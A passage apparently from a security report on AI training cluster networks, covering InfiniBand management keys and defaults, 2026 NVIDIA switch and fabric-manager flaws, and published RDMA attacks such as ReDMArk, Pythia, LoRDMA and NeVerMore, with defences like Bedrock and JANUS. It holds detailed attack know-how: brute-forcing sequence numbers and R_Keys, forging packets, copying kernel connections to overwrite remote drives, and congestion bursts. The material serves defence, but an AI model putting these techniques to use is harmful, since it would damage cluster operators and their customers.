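The laboratory responded by leaving the file open and protecting the ports with keys. Diagnostic tools then needed the management key too, so the administrators put it in the tools' configuration file, which gave intruders another place to look for it. The manager's log also began to show reports from three core switches that had received packets with the wrong key.

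The slides show another problem, which Coulter does not mention. The laboratory set the key's lease period, explained below, to 604,800 seconds, or one week. But a port on the cluster reported a lease of 14,976 seconds, a little over four hours. The setting has only 16 bits, so values above 65,535 wrap around, and 604,800 becomes 14,976. Whoever chose a week probably didn't know that the ports were using about four hours.

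### The Air Force tests of 2019

Schmitt tested a range of attacks at the Air Force Institute of Technology, the US Air Force's graduate school. The test network had three identical Linux desktop computers and one 12-port Mellanox switch, and the third computer ran the subnet manager. Schmitt assumed that the attacker had already broken into one machine. The attacks mostly used the diagnostic tools that come with InfiniBand software, because using them attracts less attention than installing malware. Many of these tools require administrator rights on the machine.

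| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace the master subnet manager | Succeeded |
| Map the network | Succeeded with the standard tools |
| Record traffic | Worked only for the attacker's own adapter |
| Change the machine's local address | Failed |
| Change the adapter's GUID | Not completed, though the firmware tool still offered the option |
| Log in to the switch through its serial port | Failed, because the port stopped responding about 10 minutes after power-up |
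| Flood a machine with pings | Two computers sent 582,000 packets per second without major packet loss |
| Install malicious firmware | Described but not tested |
| Use someone else's memory keys | Not attempted, because Schmitt found no way to alter packet fields |

To replace the master subnet manager, Schmitt used a standard tool to disable the port that connected the manager's computer to the switch. After at least 10 seconds, a manager waiting on another machine could take over, and the attacker could then re-enable the port. Schmitt did not write a malicious manager, so the test showed only that one machine could force a change of master. Schmitt concluded that every node in such a network is critical, because an administrator of any node can run commands that affect the whole fabric.

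This conclusion depends on the network's settings. A management key should have made the switch reject the command, but Schmitt's account of the takeover does not mention one. The network may well have had the key turned off, which is the software's default.

The failed attempts offer limited reassurance. Three desktop computers can't generate the load of a large cluster, and a flood aimed at the subnet administrator might have had a greater effect than one aimed at an ordinary machine. Other researchers have since forged RDMA packets. The failure to change a local address is more informative, because an Ethernet user with administrator rights can change the equivalent address with a single command.

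### The management key

The main protection against forged management packets is the management key (M_Key), a 64-bit value. Each adapter port stores one, and each switch stores one for the whole device. A packet sent to change the configuration must contain the same key as the device it targets. If it doesn't, the device drops the packet and can report the mismatch to the subnet manager.

The protection level determines what a sender without the key can still do. At level 0, anyone may read a port's settings, including the M_Key itself, so any sender can obtain the key and use it. At level 1, anyone may still read the settings, but the port returns zero in place of the key. At levels 2 and 3, a sender needs the key to read the settings as well as to change them. Los Alamos used level 2, so its diagnostic tools needed the key.

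The lease period prevents a lost key from locking the operator out. When a port receives a packet with the wrong key, it notifies the manager and starts a timer. If the manager does not respond before the lease expires, the port drops its protection so that a new manager can take control. A lease of zero never expires. A short lease helps the network recover quickly, but it also helps an attacker who can keep all the managers from responding for that long, for example by pulling their cables. A longer lease gives the operator more time to notice. With a standby manager that knows the keys, the risk is small, since Schmitt's change of master took about 10 seconds.

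If every port has the same M_Key, an attacker who learns it can reconfigure the whole subnet. The manager can avoid this by giving each port its own key. NVIDIA's *Appendix* on security features describes a version in which the manager calculates each key by hashing the port's GUID with a single secret value from the manager's configuration file. The manager can then recalculate every key after a restart, but someone who steals one port's key can't easily calculate the others.

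The secret value has to be hard to guess, however. If an administrator turns on separate keys but leaves the value at zero, the software sets it to 1. GUIDs are not secret, so anyone who knew which hash function the software used could then calculate every port's key, and the separate keys would provide very little protection.

### Keys for the manager and other services

The M_Key protects ports, while a separate value, the SM_Key, stops an unauthorized subnet manager from competing to become master. When the master finds another manager on the network, it compares that manager's SM_Key with its own. If the keys differ, the master ignores the other manager and logs it. The operator can also list the GUIDs of the machines that may run a manager, but an attacker can get around this list by tampering with an adapter so that it reports a false GUID.

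Both measures only prevent the genuine manager from handing over its role. A rogue manager can ignore the election and send commands directly to the ports, so the network also needs the M_Key.

Other management services, including congestion control, vendor diagnostics, and SHARP (which lets switches sum gradients), have their own keys. An operator who turns on only the M_Key leaves these services open. Schmitt considered the congestion-control tool particularly easy to abuse, and the tool's manual warns that misuse could break the fabric.

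The subnet administrator also needs protection from overload, because it has to handle whatever requests the nodes send. The subnet manager mostly controls its own workload, since it sends the requests itself. NVIDIA's software can limit the rate of requests from each port and the kinds of request that machines without the right key may make.

### Partition membership

Partitions divide one physical network into groups of ports, much as VLANs do on Ethernet. The lower 15 bits of a partition key identify the group, and the top bit marks a port as a full or limited member. Two ports can communicate if the 15 bits match and at least one is a full member. Limited members can therefore reach a shared server but not one another.

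The receiving adapter checks the partition key, and the neighbouring switch does too if the operator has enabled this. A program can choose only from the partitions already listed in its adapter, and changing that list requires the M_Key. An administrator of one node therefore can't add that node to another partition just by editing a file.

Coulter tested partitions on a cluster with eight compute nodes and four gateways to external file systems, hoping to merge the networks of two projects. Each project's partition contained four compute nodes and all four gateways. Queries to the subnet administrator returned routes between nodes of the same project but not between nodes of different projects. Some programs assumed the default partition and needed workarounds. The gateways were also a weak point, because an intruder on one could reach both projects. Storage servers in an AI cluster often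 pose the same risk.

Partition checks do not apply to the subnet manager's packets, which must reach every port. A customer confined to a partition could therefore send forged management packets to a port outside it, unless another control blocks them.

### Defaults and recommendations

NVIDIA's Unified Fabric Manager (UFM) combines a subnet manager with a web interface and monitoring tools. The manual for version 6.15.1, part of an older line that NVIDIA still patches, lists defaults that differ sharply from the advice in NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines*.

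| Setting | Default | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Management key | 0, meaning off | Random, with a separate key for each port |
| Protection level | 0 | 2 |
| Lease period | 0, meaning no expiry | 60 seconds |
| Limits on requests to the subnet administrator from machines without its key | Off | On |

NVIDIA also recommends a random SM_Key, a list of permitted managers, and new management keys every 24 hours (the minimum interval is 10 minutes). It advises making ordinary nodes limited members of the default partition, which connects every node to the manager, so that they can't use the partition to reach one another.

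The defaults make a new network easy to start and repair. They suit a laboratory that trusts everyone with access to its machines, but are a poor choice for a cluster shared by many teams or customers. An experienced operator of a large AI cluster will probably change them, but setting a key without also changing the protection level adds almost no security.

### Is InfiniBand harder to spoof than Ethernet?

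NVIDIA argues that central control makes InfiniBand safer than Ethernet. Nodes can't choose their own addresses or partitions, since the subnet manager assigns both and the hardware enforces them. When an Ethernet switch doesn't know where an address is, it may send the packet out of many ports, where other machines can see it. An InfiniBand switch uses only the routes the manager has set. A node also needs the manager's permission to join a multicast group, whose members receive copies of the same packets. An earlier Mellanox white paper, which Schmitt summarises, went further and claimed that several common Ethernet attacks are impossible on InfiniBand.

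The argument holds against an ordinary user, and largely against an administrator of one node, provided the keys are enabled. It is weaker against someone who can alter an adapter's firmware. Schmitt cites a 2012 test in which a researcher gave an adapter another machine's GUID, although that machine was offline. According to NVIDIA's guide, an untrusted adapter may report a false GUID or pretend to be a switch. If the manager detects the same GUID twice, it does not configure the devices involved, so an impostor can at least take the real machine off the network. If the real machine is already offline, the manager has no duplicate to detect.

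NVIDIA's remedy is a static topology file, which lists the device that belongs at each switch port. The subnet manager can then ignore or isolate a device that doesn't match. This also addresses Schmitt's complaint that the subnet manager had no apparent equivalent to Ethernet port security for keeping new machines off the network. But the operator has to update the file after every change, which is a lot of work in a cluster where hardware fails daily.

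A more basic weakness is that the M_Key, like the R_Key, is a shared value sent in plaintext, so anyone who can read a management packet in transit can reuse the key. Using separate keys limits the damage to one port or switch, and renewing them daily limits how long a stolen key works, but an attacker needs only a moment to disable a port. A digital signature would avoid the problem because it doesn't reveal the secret used to create it.

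None of these keys protects the network from the subnet manager, which creates and stores them all. The subnet manager is therefore the most important system for the operator to defend.

### The flaws of August 2026

On August 25, 2026, NVIDIA disclosed several flaws in UFM Enterprise. A week earlier it had disclosed one in NVOS and two in Cumulus Linux, its operating system for Ethernet switches. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) lists updates to NVOS for the newest InfiniBand switches and for NVIDIA's GB300 systems.

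The table below shows the access an attacker needs and NVIDIA's severity rating. The scores use CVSS, a standard scale that runs to 10. "Adjacent network" means the attacker must be on the same local network as the target.

| Component | Access required | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| UFM web interface | Adjacent network, possibly without an account | 8.8, high |
| UFM plugin interface | Adjacent network and an ordinary account | 8.0, high |
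| UFM user management and diagnostics (two flaws) | Adjacent network and an administrator account | 6.8, medium |
| UFM session management | Access to the machine itself | Medium |
| Cumulus Linux user management | An ordinary account on the switch | 7.8, high |
| Cumulus Linux link discovery | Adjacent network, no account | 7.5, high |
| NVOS remote login | Adjacent network and low privileges | High |

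*NVIDIA Releases Security Fixes for UFM Enterprise and DGX Spark* (Do Son, 2026) reported no confirmed attacks using the UFM flaws and no public attack code. The most serious flaw could let an attacker run code on the server that manages the fabric. It is unclear whether the attacker needs an account. NVIDIA's description refers to an authenticated user, but stack.watch's *NVIDIA UFM Ent Auth Bypass* (2026) shows a severity score that assumes the attacker needs no privileges. Operators should plan for an attacker without an account.

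An attacker needs only an ordinary account to exploit the plugin flaw, according to stack.watch's *Low-Priv Auth Code Injection in NVIDIA UFM Enterprise Plugin API* (2026). This matters if an operator gives many engineers accounts just to monitor the network. The two medium-rated injection flaws are described in stack.watch's *NVIDIA UFM Enterprise API command injection (CVE-2026-24167)* (2026) and *NVIDIA UFM Enterprise IBDiagnet API Command Injection (CVE-2026-24168)* (2026). A UFM administrator can already reconfigure the fabric, so these flaws mainly add control of the server that runs UFM.

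UFM's session management contained a fixed cryptographic key that an attacker could use to extract information. *NVIDIA UFM Enterprise Hard-Coded Key in Session Mgmt Exposes Privileges* (2026), from stack.watch, describes the attack as difficult. *CVE-2026-24166* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw as medium severity.

Flaws in switch software could give an intruder control of the traffic through a switch, and some switches also run the subnet manager. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24183* (2026) describes a flaw, found only in version 5.15 of Cumulus Linux, that lets a local user gain higher privileges. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24184* (2026) describes a flaw that affects many more versions, in the software that handles the messages neighbouring devices use to identify themselves. A complex attack on this software could let someone without an account run code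 on the switch.

NIST's *CVE-2026-24185 Detail* (2026) describes the NVOS flaw, through which an administrator who had restricted remote login to cryptographic keys could accidentally enable another login method. This was dangerous if nobody had replaced the default password. stack.watch's *NVIDIA NVOS SSH Auth Path Bypass in PKA-Only Mode* (2026) rates the attack as complex. NVIDIA discovered all three switch flaws itself, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIAのネットワークOSに複数の脆弱性* (2026).

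Such flaws recur. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33180* (2026) records one from February, scored 8.0, that let low-privileged users inject commands in both switch systems. NIST's *CVE-2024-0130 Detail* describes an older authentication flaw in UFM that attackers could exploit if they could reach the Ethernet management interface. Updates fix individual flaws, but operators also need to protect the management software before the next update arrives.

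### Separating the management network

Most of these attacks require the attacker to be on a network next to the management software. InfiniBand switches have a separate connection for administrators, and UFM has an Ethernet management interface. If compute nodes can reach the network these interfaces use, anyone who runs a job may be close enough to attack the management software. The operator can prevent this by connecting the interfaces to a dedicated network that only administrators' machines can reach. Serial cables can also expose a switch. In Schmitt's laboratory, one ran from the switch to an ordinary computer, and Schmitt warned that real administrators may leave such cables connected and never change the default password.

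The subnet manager's packets travel over the same InfiniBand cables as gradients and checkpoints, so a separate Ethernet network does not isolate them. NVIDIA's adapter firmware can block a host from sending or receiving subnet management packets, and NVIDIA recommends this for hosts that don't run a subnet manager. Customers who rent whole servers have administrator rights and could turn the block off, so the operator must also lock the adapter's configuration with a feature called Secure Host.

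This block would have suited Los Alamos because it applies only to queue pair 0, while requests to the subnet administrator use queue pair 1. Users could have set up their groups without being able to disable ports. The block would not stop a compromised switch or a machine that legitimately runs the manager.

These controls should hardly slow training, because partition checks run in hardware and management packets make up little of the traffic. The main burden is administrative work: giving the diagnostic tools the right keys, keeping the topology file up to date, and making sure that a standby manager has the keys if the master fails.

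## ReDMArk: forged packets and unauthorised memory access over RDMA

An attacker can forge data packets even if the subnet manager is secure. An RDMA adapter writes a packet's contents into memory if certain numbers in the packet are right, and none of those numbers proves who sent it. In 2021, Rothenberger and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested how hard these numbers are to guess on Mellanox and Broadcom adapters. Their study, ReDMArk, considers attackers in four positions, identifies ten weaknesses, demonstrates six attacks and proposes eight mitigations.

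### Where the attacker starts

The weakest attacker in the study has an ordinary account on a different machine from the victim. He can run his own RDMA programs and open legitimate connections to a server that the victim also uses. A stronger attacker has administrator rights on his own machine and can forge packets. A third is inside the network and can read the numbers in passing packets instead of guessing them, and a fourth has already planted malware on the victim's machine. A user who shares a machine with the victim has further options, which the later study *NeVerMore* explores.

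### What a forged write has to get right

Suppose machine A regularly writes to machine B's memory, and an attacker on machine C wants to overwrite some of that memory. The attacker's packet must carry A's network address, the number of the queue pair on B that A uses, the next packet sequence number, an address inside the registered memory, and the correct R_Key. On InfiniBand, it also needs a valid partition key. An attacker with administrator rights on C can copy A's address on Ethernet, but this is harder on InfiniBand.

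The list Taranov and Rothenberger published with the study's code includes six weaknesses that make the other numbers easier to guess. The adapters handed out queue pair numbers in order. An attacker who opens his own connection to B and gets number 5,000 knows that the lower numbers are probably valid too, although some of those connections may have closed. Programs also tended to place memory regions one after another. According to Xing and colleagues, the usual defence of randomising memory addresses does not apply to memory offered over RDMA. Many open-source programs start the packet sequence number at a value fixed in their code.

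The remaining three concern the R_Key. On Broadcom adapters, each new key was 256 higher than the last, and other adapters generated keys with too little randomness. Some key generators always started from the same state. One generator could also serve every protection domain (the grouping that ties keys to particular queue pairs). A key that B gives the attacker may therefore help him predict the keys it gives to other clients.

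The other four weaknesses increase the damage a correct guess can do. The protocols have no encryption or authentication, and the adapters offer few ways to detect an attack. Many programs put all their connections in a single protection domain, so any client can use any other client's key. Implicit on-demand paging lets a program register its whole address space at once, so one key can give access to all of it.

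### Trying every sequence number

A 24-bit sequence number has 16,777,216 possible values. At 10 million packets a second, an attacker could try them all in 1.7 seconds, and would need half that on average. In practice, the attack in ReDMArk took 10 seconds on Mellanox adapters and 23 on Broadcom ones, which is still very short compared with a training run that lasts for weeks. ReDMArk cites a rate of 200 million packets a second for Mellanox's ConnectX-5, at which trying every value would take about 80 milliseconds. TCP's sequence numbers normally start at a random value and have 32 bits, so there are 256 times as many to try.

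An attacker can keep trying after a wrong guess, because the receiving adapter discards the packet and keeps the connection open. The guesses also use little bandwidth. A small RDMA write occupies roughly 100 bytes on an Ethernet link, so sending 10 million a second takes about 8 gigabits per second, or 2% of a 400-gigabit link.

On a busy connection, the expected sequence number changes quickly. A 400-gigabit link carrying 4,096-byte packets sends about 12 million a second, so the counter goes through all its values every 1.4 seconds. This makes it hard for an attacker to time a forged packet to a particular moment in the transfer, but the attacker could keep sending packets with one fixed number until the counter reaches it.

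### Guessing the key

Guessing an R_Key takes longer because a wrong guess normally ends the connection. An attacker who uses his own connection then has to reconnect before trying again. Xing and colleagues measured a connection setup time of 7.04 milliseconds on a ConnectX-4 adapter. The table combines that figure with the key patterns from ReDMArk to show how much a predictable key helps the attacker.

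| What the attacker knows | Keys to try | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.3 billion | 350 days |
| Keys rise in steps of 256 | 16.8 million | 33 hours |
| Keys rise in steps of 256, and the target is among the last 1,000 before his own | 1,000 | 7 seconds |

Several connections in parallel would shorten all of these times.

An attacker who forges packets in someone else's connection can't keep guessing the key. The adapter checks the sequence number before the key, so if the attacker tries each sequence number with a wrong key, the one packet that reaches the key check will probably break the victim's connection. This disrupts the victim's work but does not change any memory.

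Sends need no key, and neither do the later packets of a long write. An attacker who forges one of those later packets with the right sequence number could therefore replace part of the data without knowing the key. Training jobs move gradients in large blocks, which may give an attacker many chances to do this.

### The six attacks

| Attack | Position required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inject packets into another client's connection | Administrator of another machine, or a place inside the network | A forged write changes memory on the server |
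| Break a connection with a malformed packet | The same | The queue pair enters an error state and cannot recover |
| Use another client's key | Ordinary user with a connection to the same server | The attacker can read or write the other client's memory |
| Use up the queue pairs | Ordinary user | New clients cannot connect |
| Overload the adapter with requests | Ordinary user | One or two machines cut other clients' read throughput by a factor of 8 to 10 |
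| Extract data after a break-in | Malware on the victim's machine | A remote machine reads the memory without leaving a trace in the server's logs |

The third attack is the most worrying for a shared storage server, because it doesn't require administrator rights or forged packets. The attacker uses their own valid connection, so they already know its queue pair and sequence numbers and only have to find the victim's key and memory address. The attack works if the server has put both clients in the same protection domain.

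An attacker needs less information to break a connection than to change memory. The forged packet must have the right address, queue pair number and sequence number, but beyond that it only needs an error that breaks the connection. For example, it can request a write on a connection that allows only reads, or state a length that doesn't match its contents. In a training job, one broken connection can stop all the GPUs that are waiting for the data.

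The attack on queue pairs works because adapters support far fewer than the 16.8 million that a 24-bit number allows. The limit was 261,359 on the Mellanox adapters and 32,707 on the Broadcom ones. When Xing and colleagues repeated the attack, it used up more than 20,000 queue pairs in 80 seconds.

### Why the victim may notice nothing

Remote writes bypass the receiving machine's software, so the software cannot log them, whether they are genuine or forged. The adapter also drops packets that fail its checks and does not notify the program. A flood of guesses might appear in the adapter's counters as a rise in sequence errors, but an administrator would have to know that such a rise can mean an attack as well as a faulty cable.

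A forged packet can also make the adapter drop the genuine packet it replaces. After accepting the forgery, the adapter expects the next sequence number, so the genuine packet looks old when it arrives. If the forged packet fits the operation in progress, the connection may continue normally with the false data. If the attacker pushes the expected sequence number further ahead, the adapter drops a series of genuine packets and the transfer stalls.

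### What a forged write could do to a model

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that alters a training run in this way, so its effects can only be inferred. A forged write to a gradient before the all-reduce would affect every copy of the model, because each accelerator receives the same sum. Random data would probably produce an extremely large or invalid number, and the loss would jump or the job would crash. Developers usually limit the size of the gradients at each step, which would also limit the harm from a single bad value. They could then return to an earlier checkpoint.

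A write to the parameters themselves would last longer, since the next checkpoint would include it. If the write reached only one copy of the model, comparing that copy's hash with the others' would reveal it. Planting a specific hidden behaviour would be much harder. The attacker would need to know which memory address held which parameter at a given moment and would probably have to make many precise changes, so editing a checkpoint file would be easier.

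Unauthorised reading may be the more practical danger. A server in the Llama 3 run held about 50 gigabytes of weights, and a 400-gigabit link can carry that in one second. However, an attacker can remotely read only memory that a program has registered. If the program has registered just a small buffer for outgoing data, the attacker has to collect the model piece by piece as it passes through.

### Random keys, separate domains and memory windows

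Several of the weaknesses have fairly simple remedies. Adapters can choose R_Keys and queue pair numbers at random, and programs can start their sequence numbers at random values. If both the queue pair number and the sequence number were unpredictable, an attacker targeting one particular connection would have to try up to 2^48 combinations, which would take 326 days at 10 million packets a second. The search would be shorter if the attacker could use any of several hundred connections. Random numbers don't help against someone who can read the packets.

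Separate protection domains stop one client from using another client's key over its own connection. They also add bookkeeping, since a server that shares memory with many clients may have to register the same memory once for each domain. A type 2 memory window is more precise because it grants access to part of a region through a single queue pair. Xing and colleagues looked at 13 publicly available RDMA systems and found none that used memory windows.

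Protection domains and memory windows do not prevent impersonation, because a forged packet arrives at the victim's own queue pair, which belongs to the right domain and has the right window. Server operators therefore also need to check where packets come from, or use the cryptographic protection that sRDMA and similar schemes offer.

Short-lived keys would limit how long a leaked or guessed key remains useful. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) recommends them, along with separate domains for each customer. It proposes running the client's RDMA software on a data processing unit (DPU), a network adapter with its own processors, so that these rules are enforced close to the network. A program can also reduce its exposure by registering only the memory it needs to share and leaving on-demand paging off.

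### Bedrock: checking senders in the switch

Xing and colleagues built Bedrock to add the missing checks without changing the adapters or the RDMA software. It runs on programmable switches, which can examine and alter the RDMA fields of each packet at full speed. The switch keeps a list of which network address belongs at which port. If an attacker on machine C sends a packet with A's address, the switch drops it because it came in through the wrong port. If he uses C's own address, the receiving adapter rejects the packet. A conventional source-address filter on each switch port should provide much of the same protection.

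Two programs on one machine share a port, so Bedrock can't use the port to tell them apart. Instead, it records which program owns each queue pair using eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the operating system. When a program connects, Bedrock replaces the destination number in the program's settings with the program's own queue pair number. The switch next to the server looks up that number and restores the correct destination. A program therefore can't address a queue pair on the server that belongs to someone else's connection.

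The switch can't recompute the end-to-end checksum after changing the number, so Bedrock turns that checksum off. Xing and colleagues consider it redundant because Ethernet has its own checksum, but the Ethernet checksum covers one link at a time and would miss an error inside a switch. This is a drawback for training clusters where silent data corruption is already a problem.

Bedrock also enforces rules on memory ranges and operations, limits the number of queue pairs per user, and counts the different R_Keys each machine has tried. It copies the details of each read and write request to a separate logging server, eight requests to a packet, which gives administrators a record that RDMA normally lacks.

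The test network used a switch with 32 ports of 100 gigabits per second and machines with 25-gigabit ConnectX-4 adapters. In tests, Bedrock detected or blocked all the attacks. On a standard database benchmark, requests took 3.2% longer on average and throughput fell by 1.0%. With request patterns from real services, the figures were 2.94% and 0.09%. Setting up a connection took 7.11 milliseconds instead of 7.04. On a programmable network card, by contrast, throughput fell by up to 53%, depending on the check.

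These overheads are low, but a 25-gigabit adapter is far slower than those in current AI clusters. The switch also has limited space, and the access rules alone can fill more than two thirds of the special memory it uses to match address ranges.

### Newer checks on DPUs and Slingshot

*JANUS* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) moved such checks from the switch to a DPU in each server. The DPU can check traffic between two programs on the same machine, which Bedrock would have to send out to a switch and back. It also inspects the messages that set up and close connections, which Bedrock does not cover. Operators can write rules for individual queue pairs, for example to allow reads and block writes. On NVIDIA's BlueField-3, the system kept up with a 200-gigabit link, and 99% of packets took no more than 4.33 microseconds. The design assumes that an intruder with administrator rights on the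 server can't control its DPU, so the operator has to keep that access separate.

Slingshot, a supercomputer network from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), divides traffic into numbered virtual networks. Its switches can be set to deliver a packet only if the sending and receiving adapters have access to the same virtual network. The adapter's driver decides which users on a machine may join, based on their Linux user or group ID. It checks only when a program creates an endpoint, the Slingshot equivalent of a queue pair, so the check doesn't delay later packets.

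This check fails in containers, the isolated environments in which many clusters run jobs. A user can have administrator rights inside a container and take on any user ID there. Kubernetes, the most common software for managing containers, also runs them all under one user on the host, so the driver can't tell customers apart. Friese, Eleliemy and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap*, changed the driver to check the container's network namespace, an identifier that the user inside can't alter. Each job can get its own virtual network, and a container that requests one doesn't start until it gets it. After a job ends, the system waits at least 30 seconds before reusing its network's number, so that leftover processes can't join the next customer's network.

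This would keep an attacker in one job from sending RDMA packets to another, even if he had guessed every key, but it would not separate members of the same job. An intruder with administrator rights on the host could also change the driver's settings and reach any virtual network the adapter is allowed to use.

### Have newer adapters fixed these problems?

ReDMArk tested adapters that were on sale by 2021, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the key-guessing tests on the latest models. Manufacturers may have improved how they generate keys, but the 24-bit sequence number is part of the packet format, so a new adapter can't simply lengthen it. Heer and colleagues still called the R_Key and sequence checks insufficient in 2025, but they relied on the earlier studies.

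*Noisy Neighbor* (2025) provides newer evidence on resource exhaustion. It tested a BlueField-3 shared by several containers, each with its own virtual adapter. One group of attacks filled the card's caches and used up its queue pairs, and another overloaded it with requests that take a lot of processing. Both disturbed other containers on the same card, even though virtual adapters are meant to keep customers apart. The paper proposes a defence, still only a concept, that monitors each container's use of the card and classifies its behaviour. An operator can avoid the problem now by giving each training job whole servers, although jobs would still share the storage servers' adapters.

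### Pythia: timing another user's memory accesses

An attacker can learn whether another user has accessed particular data without breaking any rule on keys. *Pythia*, published in 2019, exploits a timing side channel in an RDMA adapter's cache. The attacker and the victim both have legitimate connections to the same server. The attacker evicts the victim's entry from the cache and later times a read of the target data. A fast reply means the victim has accessed the data since the eviction.

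Manufacturers don't publish how this cache is organised, so the researchers worked it out for the ConnectX-4, which let them push out an entry with far fewer requests. They tested four types of adapter in a laboratory and a public cloud. One cycle took 57 microseconds, and the guesses were about 97% accurate. Xing and colleagues later reproduced the attack with similar accuracy. Bedrock's logging server detected the unusual pattern of reads, and the switch then blocked them.

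At 57 microseconds per cycle, an attacker could make more than 17,000 observations a second. On a storage server, these might show when a training job saves a checkpoint or which parts of a dataset it is reading, but they would not reveal any weights.

### Slowing a cluster with short bursts

An attacker can also disrupt training through congestion control, without guessing any keys. RoCE normally relies on a network that does not drop packets. To avoid drops, priority-based flow control (PFC) lets a switch pause the device sending to it when its queue becomes too long. A second mechanism, DCQCN, is meant to prevent these pauses. Switches mark packets when a queue grows, the receiver notifies the sender, and the sender cuts its rate quickly, then raises it slowly.

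*LoRDMA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed how attackers can exploit the interaction between the two mechanisms. Several compromised machines send short bursts to the same switch port at once. A new flow under DCQCN starts at the full speed of the link, so the queue overflows before congestion control can react. The switch pauses its neighbours, whose own queues then fill up. DCQCN treats these queues as ordinary congestion and slows down unrelated traffic, including flows that share no link with the bursts. The attackers measure round-trip times to see whether the attack is working, and adjust the length of the bursts.

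The bursts in the first simulations lasted between 0.1 and 5 milliseconds. The victims recover slowly, so the attackers can stay silent most of the time, and their low average traffic makes them hard to spot. In larger simulations, compromising about 2% of the machines affected nearly all flows and reduced performance by 8% to 53% on average. On a real cloud cluster, the attack cut performance by 18% to 56% in NCCL Tests, a benchmark of the communication operations that training jobs use. If that loss is in throughput, an all-reduce would take between 1.2 and 2.3 times as long. Training would slow by less when accelerators can keep computing while they wait for data.

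Encryption and sender checks don't stop this attack, because the bursts can consist of valid packets. Operators can limit how fast each customer sends, but training jobs also produce bursts at full speed whenever they combine gradients. A limit low enough to stop the attack could therefore slow the jobs it is supposed to protect.

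## NeVerMore: from an ordinary user account to a remote disk

The attacker in ReDMArk needed administrator rights to forge a packet. NeVerMore (Taranov et al., 2022) showed that an attacker on the victim's own machine can forge packets from an ordinary user account. The study used forged packets against NVMe over Fabrics, a protocol that lets a server use a solid-state drive in another machine as if the drive were local. The attacker could overwrite data on the remote drive without permission to open any file on it.

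### How a server uses a drive in another machine

NVMe is the usual protocol between a server and the solid-state drives inside it. NVMe over Fabrics sends the same commands over a network in messages called capsules. The machine using the drive is the client, and the machine containing it runs a program called the target. On Linux, the client is normally part of the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. The kernel opens the RDMA connection and presents the remote drive as a local disk, on which an administrator can create a file system.

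A drive stores numbered blocks, and its commands refer to blocks, not to files or users. When someone opens a checkpoint, the client's kernel checks the file permissions and then translates the file into block numbers. The target carries out any valid command that arrives on the connection, so anyone who can insert a command there bypasses the permission check.

A small write, usually under 4,096 bytes, travels inside the capsule as an ordinary RDMA send. For larger transfers, the client's command contains a memory address and an R_Key. The target fetches the data from the client's memory, or delivers it there, then sends a response. The client never reads the target's memory directly. Under the RDMA specification from NVM Express (2023), the industry group that maintains the protocol, an attempt to do so causes a connection error.

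### Copying a connection that the kernel owns

Any user can create a queue pair and enter its destination by hand. None of the adapters that Taranov and colleagues tested checked whether another queue pair on the machine already had the same destination. An attacker can therefore create a second queue pair that points to the kernel's connection on the storage server. The adapter sends its packets from the machine's genuine address, and RDMA packets omit the sending queue pair's number, so the storage server can't distinguish them from the kernel's. Creating the second queue pair sends nothing over the network, so it is hard to detect.

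The attacker still needs the destination's queue pair number and the current sequence number. NeVerMore examined 31 adapters of five Mellanox and Broadcom models. As in ReDMArk, all assigned queue pair numbers in order, and after each restart they began from a fixed value between 16 and 1,536. Servers often connect to their remote drives while starting up, so those connections tend to get low, predictable numbers.

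Sequence numbers started at random, but the attack tool could try all 16.8 million values in 1.6 seconds on a 25-gigabit ConnectX-6 Dx adapter. A forged queue pair stopped after 128 packets because it received no acknowledgements, so the tool created many queue pairs and reset them in turn.

The tool also works from another machine if the attacker has administrator rights there and can take the client's network address. Schmitt failed to change a local address on InfiniBand, but Taranov and colleagues succeeded every time with a standard diagnostic tool. The subnet manager restored the correct address, but this could take several seconds, which is long enough to start the attack. A management key should stop an attacker from changing the address.

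### Three ways to disrupt a connection

Packet injection was the first of four attacks on RDMA. The other three slow, close or prevent connections.

One attack forges congestion notifications, the packets that tell a sender to slow down. Their sequence number is always zero, so the attacker needs only the victim's queue pair number. Ten million forged notifications, sent over 20 seconds, reduced a connection's throughput from 2,713 megabytes per second to 0.04. The attack requires administrator rights and works on RoCE.

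Another attack targets the RDMA connection manager, the kernel software that opens and closes connections. The manager accepted a disconnect request from any program on the network if the request contained the right queue pair number and two 32-bit keys. The keys crossed the network in plaintext. They were also predictable, because the kernel combined one random starting value with a counter, and successive keys often differed by a single bit. A user on the victim's machine could work out the state of this key generator within an hour. The storage software accepted the forged request and closed the connection, even though the request had not broken the connection in the adapter.

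The last attack uses up the machine's RDMA connections. The limit on connections applied to the whole machine rather than to each user, so one user could take every free connection and stop the kernel from opening more. An attacker who also forced a remote drive to disconnect could keep it unavailable for a long time.

### Seven attacks on remote storage

Taranov and colleagues applied these methods to the two most popular implementations of NVMe over Fabrics, one in the Linux kernel and the other in the Storage Performance Development Kit (SPDK), which runs outside the kernel for speed. The table shows which attacks still worked with IPsec enabled, a standard method of encrypting and authenticating traffic between two network addresses.

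| Attack | Effect | Ordinary user on the client or target, with IPsec | Administrator of another machine, with IPsec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forge a storage request | The target carries out a false command | Works | Blocked |
| Forge a response | The client reuses memory too early, and the target stores corrupted data | Works | Blocked |
| Overwrite memory | The victim uses false data | Works, but is much harder against the Linux kernel | Blocked |
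| Use up connections | New connections fail | Works unless the administrator has set limits | Not possible |
| Forge congestion notifications | The connection slows down | Not possible without administrator rights | Blocked |
| Forge a disconnect request | The drive is temporarily unavailable | Works | Works |
| Send an invalid packet | The connection breaks | Works | Blocked |

The first attack wrote forged blocks to the remote drive with both implementations. As in ReDMArk, the receiving adapter then discarded the next genuine request as a duplicate. The SPDK client accepted the response to the forged request as the response to its own, so it would treat a lost write as successful. The Linux client instead ignored the unexpected response, waited for one that never came, and disconnected. An administrator might notice the disconnection, but it could look like an ordinary network fault.

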